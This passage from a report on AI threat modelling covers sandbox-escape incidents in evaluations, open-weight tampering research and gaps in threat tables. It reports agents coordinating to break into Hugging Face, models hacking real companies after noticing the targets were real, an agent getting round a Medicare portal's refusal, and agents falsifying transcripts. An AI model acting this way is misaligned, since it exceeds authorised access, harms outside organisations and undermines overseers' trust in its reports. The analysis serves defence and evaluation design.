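| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

The belief that the agents were offline had thus been false for 46 days when the attack on Hugging Face began. The May observation never reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff who investigated the June alert decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart.

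Another assumption was that the agents were isolated from one another. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a threat model entry describing one agent with one task would have underestimated what they could do.

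The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The motive affects which assets agents would look for, so someone listing threats who expected them to seek only answer keys might leave the scoring system unprotected.

METR's researchers spent only six days on site, focused on the period from July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyze the transcripts. They didn't check OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI's investigation.

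### An open path at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs, across three incidents, led to unauthorized access. Anthropic's models didn't have to overcome a barrier. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text.

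In this case, the model's instructions included a written statement that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew this.

The false statement did harm in two ways. It left the path open, and it also gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

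- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but kept going. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one.

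Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that these weren't controlled comparisons. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right about the open connection, but less so about Opus 4.7, which continued after its own observations had corrected the false belief.

Other developers had the same problem. In August, Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* (Attack of the Fanboy), which relays BBC reporting. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar cause for Google's incident.

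Irregular says that in late July it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they all shared one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The public learned about Google's case last, in September. OpenAI's part in this is separate from the Hugging Face attack. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

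An outside tester can add independence, but here it also created a common point of failure. Four developers relied on Irregular's isolation, so all four could be wrong about it at once, and those that hadn't checked it themselves couldn't have found the error by consulting each other.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on the internet. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the portal's restrictions after it was refused certain information. The agent was supposed to be online, so the case doesn't show that an isolation assumption failed.

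Here the portal's owner faced an outside attack from another company's software. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", but the prime minister said an investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the access (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Documents that the government released in November show long delays in reporting the access. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, but didn't email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September 10, 83 days after the access. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the access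 nine days after the email. The case has strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

### How a model exposes a false assumption

Isolation was one of the E's in the earlier notation for a certificate's claim, meaning a condition on the environment that nobody examines during an evaluation. With a conventional product, a false E can go unnoticed for years because no attacker happens to look for it. In the sandbox cases, the model was already inside the environment with the skill and a reason to search for a way forward, and its actions exposed the error.

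The reason was often that the model was stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target. The Medicare agent also changed its approach after it failed to get the data it was looking for.

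An environment may look well isolated as long as the tasks are solvable. A developer that tests a new sandbox with a few easy tasks could see no suspicious activity even if there is an open path out of the sandbox.

When people rely on an assumption, those in charge also tend to learn late that it has failed. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI realized its own agents were involved. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, three months before the review, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

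### Turning isolation into a tested requirement

An author can move the sandbox inside the target of evaluation, so that the developer has to provide evidence of its isolation. For a hacking evaluation, the requirement might have four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named engineer at the developer is responsible for the isolation, even if a vendor supplies the environment |
| Test before each run | A small program in the sandbox tries to reach an outside server that the developer controls, both directly and through every shared service; the run can't start if anything arrives |
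| Continuous monitoring | Equipment outside the sandbox records every connection and compares it with a short list of permitted ones |
| Stopping rule | If a connection isn't on the list, staff have 30 minutes to prove that it's a false alarm, or all runs of that type stop |

A laboratory can test this by opening a path before a run and checking that the run doesn't start. It can also open one during a run and time how long the system takes to stop.

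It matters who is responsible for checking, because two companies can each assume the other has done it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for any developer that uses an outside tester, since the developer decides whether to run its model in the tester's environment.

The test before each run would probably have caught the problem at Irregular, because it would have found the connection on an affected machine even if the model never used it. Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker check, since an open path shows up there only if a model uses it. If reviewers had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

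Such a test is less likely to find flaws like the one OpenAI's agents exploited, because it covers only the routes its author knows about. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. This matches the threat better, but the testing models also need containment that holds against the same abilities. One option is to surround the sandbox with a dummy network and give the model a task that has no solution. If the model gets out, it reaches only dummy machines.

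Monitoring shouldn't depend entirely on what agents record about themselves. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI improved its detection methods with hindsight, so they may do less well against a new kind of behavior.

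Internet access can also distort the results of an evaluation, which gives evaluators another reason to monitor connections. NIST reports that its AI evaluation center, CAISI, searched old transcripts and found models looking up answers to hacking exercises online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to search for this behavior proactively.

The stopping rule is perhaps the most important part, since OpenAI had an alert in June and decided to continue. Under its new rule, which reverses the burden of proof, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

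The rule will sometimes stop harmless work. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a program the size of the one Anthropic reviewed would have about 14 false alarms. At two hours each, they would cause 28 hours of delay, which seems acceptable for a test that runs with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's experience in July shows that fixing the route staff found is not enough to justify restarting. The owner should also repeat the whole test and confirm that nothing gets out by any known route.

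Some agents, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, are supposed to be online, so the developer can't test them for network isolation. It can instead require them to stop when a site refuses access, and test this on its own copy of a site. It also needs an up-to-date list of security contacts for the organizations its agents are likely to visit, so that a warning doesn't go to an inbox that staff check once a day.

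## What changes when users hold the weights

The sandbox rules in the previous section work because a named engineer can stop a run when something gets out of the sandbox. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on an office server or a laptop with full internet access, and the developer cannot stop it.

### One model under three deployments

Suppose a developer offers the same model in all three ways, with an insurance company as the customer that hosts its own copy. The table takes eight lines that could appear in a problem definition and gives each a status:

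- Enforced: the system, or controls that the developer operates, make the line true, at least most of the time.
- Promised: someone has signed a contract to make it true.
- Hoped for: some users have their own reasons to do it, but nobody has to.
- False: the author already knows that the line doesn't hold.

| Line | Hosted | Customer-hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators follow the developer's policies | Promised, in employment contracts | Promised by the insurer | False: anyone can be the administrator, including an attacker |
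| Only vetted people can touch the machines | Promised by the data center | Promised by the insurer | False: users choose and control the machines |
| The model reaches only permitted networks and tools | Enforced by the developer's firewall and software | Promised: the insurer sets up the firewall | Hoped for |
| Corrected versions replace faulty ones | Enforced: the developer replaces the model for everyone | Promised, within 30 days | Hoped for: an attacker keeps whichever version works best |
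| Someone logs the requests | Enforced | Promised; the developer can ask to see the log | Hoped for |
| Only people who passed a check can use the model | Enforced | Promised: the insurer admits only its own staff | False: users don't need an account |
| The model refuses prohibited requests | Enforced, though some jailbreaks work | Enforced against ordinary staff; promised by administrators, who could retrain the model | False soon after release |
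| The developer can withdraw the model | Enforced | Promised: the insurer deletes its copy when the contract ends | False |

Even the hosted column contains two promises, one about staff and one about the building. In the middle column, the developer can at least sue the insurer, but it must first discover the breach, and the evidence is on the insurer's premises.

When users hold a model's weights, the assumption that its refusals will hold becomes false soon after release, because removing them has become easy and popular. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that, according to the maker of one removal tool, people have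 used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The model and download counts don't show how many people use the altered models or what harm the models do.

### Objectives that nobody has to meet

In a hosted deployment, the user, the administrator and the person guarding the machine are usually different people, so each can limit what the others do. An administrator can ban a user, and a guard can keep a dismissed administrator out of the building. Someone who downloads the weights takes on all three roles and may also be the attacker.

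An objective for the environment has to be something that somebody will carry out. When users hold the weights, the administrator can be the attacker, so an objective such as "the administrator shall leave the refusals in place" relies on the attacker to stop the attack. The tracing table would still look complete with this objective in it. A license can also forbid removing the refusals, which may influence companies that care about their legal position but does little to stop a person the developer can't identify.

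When users hold the weights, several of the environment conditions (the E's defined earlier) are false, so the certificate's claim no longer supports any conclusion about security. Its author can either claim less or rely on R, the part that the laboratory tests, instead of those conditions. For an open-weight model, R can include only protections in the weights themselves, because users can discard everything around them.

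A hospital that downloads the model for its own use is in a better position because it can write its own problem definition, with itself as the operator. It can vet its staff and lock its server room, so someone can again meet the environment's objectives for the hospital's patient data. This doesn't help the developer work out what strangers might do with their copies.

### Which threats disappear and which appear

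Publishing a model's weights removes the threat of their theft and several threats that come from the provider. A user who runs the model on their own machine no longer has to worry that the provider reads their prompts, quietly substitutes a cheaper model, or leaks data to other customers on the same hardware. Some of these threats return if the user rents a machine from a cloud company. Theft can also become a threat again if a user such as a hospital fine-tunes its copy on patient records, because the altered weights may reveal some of them.

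The new threats mostly come from users' ability to change the model. A user can remove its refusals or train it to be better at a harmful task. Someone can also plant hidden behavior in a copy and offer it to others as an improved version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

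Some of this damage is accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless documents can weaken its refusals without noticing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a range of models. A threat model that lists only malicious tampering leaves out this risk.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Anthropic recently reported that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could find this partly because it runs the model itself. The service in the earlier worked misuse entry relied on the same kind of control. Without the filter and the bans, it added five times the permitted number of successful attempts. An equally capable open-weight model is in the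 same position as that unprotected service once someone removes its refusals.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

If users can change the weights, testing only the released version will underestimate the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the whole range of variants that others might make, and treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

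Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model further, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, first to stop the model from refusing requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

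Removing the refusals worked almost completely. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The additional training had mixed results:

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Specialist questions, with a web browser | 264 practice challenges, with a terminal and a web browser |
| Change | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
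| Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, by small margins | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold in both fields. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which a narrow course of training didn't fix.

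The test was demanding in some respects, since few attackers have OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full abilities. They used a small training dataset and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone can now connect the same weights to better tools than those available in August 2025, when the test was done, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

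Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. For most open models, then, the developer's safety results show how the unmodified version behaves but reveal little about what an attacker could turn it into.

### Tamper resistance in earlier claims and current tests

Developers would have an easier decision if they could train a model to keep its safeguards when someone alters it. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defenses, and often reported that they withstood thousands of harmful training examples. Outside testers then broke them much faster. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance that such testers had confirmed at only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. That applied even to methods designed to resist tampering. (They make an exception for filtering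 the training data, which the next subsection covers.)

The disagreement came partly from weak or inconsistent tests, so Hossain and colleagues built a common test. They ran nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open models, five of which had extra defenses. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help.

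The researchers counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. When they maximized harmfulness alone, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. That model agreed to harmful requests but was probably no longer much use to anyone making them.

Even with this condition, all 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack. The TAR defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one, a loss few developers would accept. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights), but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

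The researchers also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned one defense against it, the score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the defenses they tuned this way brought the score below 0.82. A defense can therefore look excellent if its designers test it against a weak attacker. It may still be useful against accidental damage, and claiming this is reasonable as long as that scope is stated in the specification.

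### Filtering the training data

All of these defenses try to make a model refuse to use dangerous knowledge it contains. Another approach is to keep that knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

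Their filter works in up to two stages. A program first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents pass without being flagged. A small model trained on labeled examples can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

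They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best earlier defenses in the comparison.

The attack ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an illustrative $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data, rather than computing, to be the main bottleneck. Their attack used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents. The collection and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on comparable data, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to get.

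Only the first attacker has to do the work of altering the model. Once the altered model is published, anyone else can download it in less than a day with no special skill. If it runs on an ordinary computer, this scores 0 for attack potential. An author who claims that tampering requires a certain effort should state that the claim holds only until someone shares an altered model.

Another limit of filtering is that the filtered models made good use of a scientific abstract containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Adding a second defense, which disrupts the model's processing of the filtered topics, mostly prevented this. No combination of defenses held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model gives limited extra help if a person could find the same text with an ordinary search, though it may understand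 the text better than a novice would.

The method also seems to work for specialist knowledge but not for general behavior, such as toxic language, which a model can produce without precise facts. Removing only part of the data on a subject may achieve very little, because the model can still learn from the text that remains. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

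How well filtering works for frontier models is uncertain, since they are much larger than the models in these experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, undoing the most thorough filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training. This advantage grew with model size, but undoing the filtering also took a smaller share of the original training compute in larger models. Whether the results carry over to models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text was still unknown in October 2026, when *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) set out to measure it.

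An author could turn this kind of evidence into an objective that a laboratory could test, such as "after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a named collection, the model shall score no better than an agreed limit on a named test". Passing would not rule out success by attackers with better data or methods, and O'Brien and colleagues say the same about their own attacks.

### Fine-tuning through a hosted interface

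A developer can also let customers change a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy on them, and the customer uses that copy over the network. The developer still controls the accounts, logs, updates and withdrawal, so most of the hosted column stays the same, but the line about refusals becomes much less certain. Researchers used an interface of this kind in the case mentioned earlier, when they removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples.

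When users fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer can check the uploaded data, add safety examples during training, and test or repair the finished model. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses during and after fine-tuning need a provider that controls the process, so they are unavailable for downloaded weights.

Checking the data is probably the weakest of these measures, because someone can write examples that look harmless individually but together change the model's behavior. Testing the finished model is better, though hidden behavior may not show up in the test. The developer should therefore keep filtering the model's answers while customers use it, which doesn't depend on knowing how the model became harmful.

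Before an open release, a developer can also offer a model through a hosted interface to see what people do when they can alter the model. Casper and colleagues argue that such a developer would normally leave the data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse. Users would then have little reason to disguise harmful data. This argument seems less convincing for serious attackers, who could wait for the weights.

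### Closed weights on the customer's premises

The insurer's copy is another intermediate case. Besides the contract, the developer can use *hardware locking*, which ties the model to particular secure machines so that a copied file won't run elsewhere. If the machines also need a new decryption key every month, the developer can withdraw the model by withholding the next one. This enforces the recall that the contract only promises, provided that the hardware protects the key. But the customer can open the server and, as the section on physical security explained, may be able to defeat that protection. Casper and colleagues also think the specialized hardware would be too expensive for some developers, and expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications.

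The developer could instead keep part of the model on its own server. The customer's machine does some of the calculation and sends intermediate results to the server, which does the rest. The developer can withdraw the model by switching off its part. For a language model, the two machines have to communicate for every token, which is slow, and the customer can't work offline. Attackers can also fairly easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

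Each additional customer who holds the weights adds another chance of a leak. If 40 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of one another, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer faces all the misuse threats in the open-weight column. Its honest customers gain little, since the developer never prepared the model for open release and researchers may have no legal right to study the leaked copy.

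### A release that nobody can reverse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, but copies that users had already downloaded would still work.

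A small error in a risk estimate matters more for an open release because the developer cannot withdraw the weights. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will add 0.005 successful attacks a year, and the true figure is 0.05. If the developer hosts the model, notices the error after a year and withdraws it, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05. If the model is open and attackers keep using it at the same rate for ten years, the expected number is 0.5. Attackers would probably switch to better models before then, but the developer cannot control when.

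A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but releasing them can't be undone, which is a good argument for releasing in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) takes this approach. The company, which has released two open-weight models, wants developers to judge both the model and how prepared the world is for it, and to choose the most open option the evidence supports. The drawback of waiting is that outside researchers and defenders don't have the weights in the meantime.

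### Absolute capability or added risk

Even a developer with good test results has to decide what to compare them with. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI answered no to two questions. The first, whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, is about *absolute capability* after modification. The second, whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, is about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

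The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equally good one, and honest users lose its benefits. Open weights have considerable benefits. Outsiders can examine them directly and test modified versions without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Users can also keep their data on site and continue using a model that a provider might have withdrawn.

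Hugging Face needed this kind of control after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. CBS News reports that it used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models flagged its analysis of the attack as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urging policymakers not to prohibit them. Many signatories sell products that work with open models or run on the same hardware, so they have a stake in the outcome. The Hugging Face example is stronger evidence than the letter because it shows a defender who needed a model without the usual restrictions.

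The main problem with judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points, the best open model scores 80, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 3 points. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 101, even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

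The result also depends heavily on the comparison. One way to measure added risk is an *uplift trial*, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as a comparison between people who have the model and a control group without it. With invented numbers, a trial on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task might go like this:

| What the novices can use | Share who complete the task |
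|---|---|
| Internet search only | 2% |
| Search and the best existing open model | 5% |
| Search and the new model | 6% |

The new model adds four percentage points over search but only one over the existing open model, and a developer could truthfully report either number. To detect a one-point difference reliably, the developer would need thousands of participants in each group, far more than it could easily recruit.

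A developer that respects an absolute limit can't keep others from crossing it. If someone else has already released a model above the limit, holding back a similar one protects very few people. Supporters of a limit can reply that the first model may be hard to use or expensive to run, and that each new release above the limit makes it harder to agree on any limit.

This disagreement becomes more pressing as open models catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and Hossain and colleagues describe a lag of "several months". OpenAI began treating one of its hosted products as High in biology in July 2025, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would put open models at that level between January and July 2026. That is only a projection, and general benchmarks may not track dangerous abilities well, especially if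 developers filter their training data. Some newer evidence suggests the gap is small, though it comes from a developer. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the top closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

If the lag is real, the safeguards on a hosted model mainly give society time to prepare, and how it uses that time matters a great deal. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and they call for investment in defenses outside the model against biological and cyber threats.

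A problem definition is better based on absolute capability than on added risk, because competitors' releases don't change whether "a modified copy can help a novice make a known biological agent" is true. A developer can still legitimately accept that threat and publish on the grounds that its model adds little risk beyond existing ones. If it does, it should name the model it used for comparison and the date, and say whether it modified that model as thoroughly as its own. Wallace and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with, so their comparison probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added.

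## What written threat tables leave out

An omitted threat is harder to correct for than a weak entry, because evaluators take the list as given and the tracing rules apply only to what is on it. For ordinary software, researchers have at least measured how well people find threats.

### Measuring what people miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, tested STRIDE, the six-category method described at the start, on 57 students in the last year of a master's in computer science. In the core study, 41 students in ten teams of three to five analyzed a medium-sized system for publishing newspapers online, with about 50 pages of documentation, including 30 use cases. Three teams covered the whole system, and the other seven each chose a part of it. The remaining 16 students later analyzed a similar system that already had login and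 permission controls, to test whether the results would hold there too.

The researchers counted valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats. They concluded that STRIDE isn't hard to learn but takes a lot of time, and that many threats go undetected.

Checking each entry in a finished threat table can reveal incorrect threats, but not the ones the team overlooked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 50 threats and a team lists 25, of which 20 are correct. The team's *precision* is 80% (20 of 25) and its *recall* is 40% (20 of 50). A reader who checks the 25 entries will find that most are correct and see no sign that 30 threats are missing.

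Measuring recall also requires a reference list, and whoever writes it can overlook threats too, so the true share of missed threats may be higher than the measured one. A later replication, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), describes the students' precision and recall as "higher" and their productivity as lower, which sounds more favorable than the original conclusion. The original seems safer to rely on, since "higher" depends on what the results are compared with.

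One reason threats go missing from STRIDE tables is that analysts write down their security assumptions first and later use them to discard threats that don't apply. For example, a team that assumes only staff can add documents to an assistant's search index will discard the threat of hidden instructions in those documents, and the table won't list that threat even if the assumption is wrong. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), which draws on assumptions collected from students and experts, notes that assumptions strongly influence the scope of threat modeling but often get little attention.

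The study is good evidence that capable people with a sound method miss many threats, but it doesn't show what percentage they would miss for a hosted frontier model. Experienced professionals may miss fewer threats than students, although they also have trouble. A case study cited in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* found 21 challenges to threat modeling in a company with five software projects. On the other hand, the newspaper system had 30 documented use cases, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and STRIDE's 12 checklists for finding threats predate large language models.

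A team can also ask a language model to draft the list. Researchers could score the draft in the same way, provided the model hasn't seen the reference list. Scandariato and colleagues put their experimental material online, so a current model may have learned it in training, and a good score on the newspaper system would be weak evidence of how well the model would do on a new system. A longer draft isn't necessarily better. An early Microsoft prototype generated a very long list of threats that users had to prune, and a reviewer tired from deleting false threats may delete a real one.

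### What researchers and standards cover

Authors who doubt their own brainstorming can take threats from research and published standards, but these sources also have gaps. Zhou and colleagues sorted 120 studies of hosted language models, published from 2020 to 2026, by the security goal each addressed.

| Goal | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral integrity: the model follows the provider's policy and gives priority to the right instructions | 53 | 44.2% |
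| Confidentiality of user and training data | 46 | 38.3% |
| Confidentiality of the model and application | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity: customers get the model and the bill they agreed to | 7 | 5.8% |
| Availability and cost | 5 | 4.2% |
| Accountability: people can trace outputs and audit behavior | 5 | 4.2% |

A study can count toward more than one goal, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last three goals together appear in only 16 studies, or 13.3%.

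None of the 50 defenses in the collection protects against attacks on availability and cost, and none addresses an attacker in the supply chain. Only seven studies span more than one layer of the service, and each concerns a single goal. The provider appears as an adversary in 20 of the 50 defenses but in only 6 of the 70 studies that attack or measure services. Just two of those six examine providers that misreport what they serve. Designers are building defenses against dishonest providers, but few studies have examined how such providers would behave.

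Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their sample. Their searches ended in June 2026 and missed some studies. Recent work is underrepresented, with 28 studies from 2025 against 55 from 2024, partly because newer papers have fewer citations and so are harder to find. One author classified all the studies and a second checked a random 30. They agreed least on whether a defense had faced adaptive attacks. Research on behavioral integrity is so extensive that the team included only representative examples, while they tried to collect everything on service integrity and cost. The true imbalance is therefore probably greater than 44.2% against 13.3%.

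Even an accurate count of studies would measure how much attention researchers give a threat, not how dangerous it is. An author who builds a threat list from the literature will find plenty about jailbreaks and very little about billing fraud. Jailbreaks may well deserve more studies, but the literature will have this imbalance whether or not it suits the customer.

Standards don't fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues checked seven groups of frameworks and regulations against the same six goals. They counted a goal as covered if the document lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if it offers only general governance or addresses a related problem. None of the seven requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the billed token count is right. Several address the related problem of malicious files from suppliers, but safeguards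 against those wouldn't reveal a provider that quietly serves a cheaper model. The earlier audit suggests this concern is practical, since 11 of 31 services differed from the published weights.

The reverse is true of attacks that run up costs. They appear in the Top 10 list for language model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, in the attack catalog MITRE ATLAS, and in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance. An author who borrows from any of these will have an entry on runaway bills, but the research contains no tested defense to go with it. NIST's profile for generative AI doesn't list resource abuse, so an author who used only that document would miss both problems.

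### Two published threat models against one checklist

An author can check a borrowed threat table for gaps before relying on it. The checklist below lists seven gaps that earlier sections suggest are likely. This section applies it to two threat models. The first, by Zhou and colleagues, has 25 classes of attack. The second, from *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), was developed for a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. That model groups attacks under three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access.

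| Possible gap | Zhou and colleagues | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|
| The provider as adversary | Present, as one of six classes of adversary | No class of its own; they sort threats by technique |
| Harm to outsiders | Partly: a jailbreak counts as a breach of the provider's policy, but its victims don't appear | Present for patients, who may receive unsafe care |
| Failures with no attacker | Excluded: errors without an adversary are out of scope | No place for them, since every analysis starts from an attacker's goal |
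| Chains of minor steps | One worked example; the main table rates attacks separately | Present, and the main purpose of the method |
| Interactions among agents | Left as an open problem | One model, with software that plans tasks and calls tools |
| Changes after deployment | Partly: covers a secret switch of models, but has no entry for an announced update | Meant for early development, so a later change needs a new analysis |
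| Controls assumed by reference | General cloud security is out of scope, so readers have to find those controls elsewhere | Largely avoided: the method attaches named controls to particular steps |

Each model covers something the other lacks, so a hospital could combine them, taking the dishonest provider from one and the attack chains from the other.

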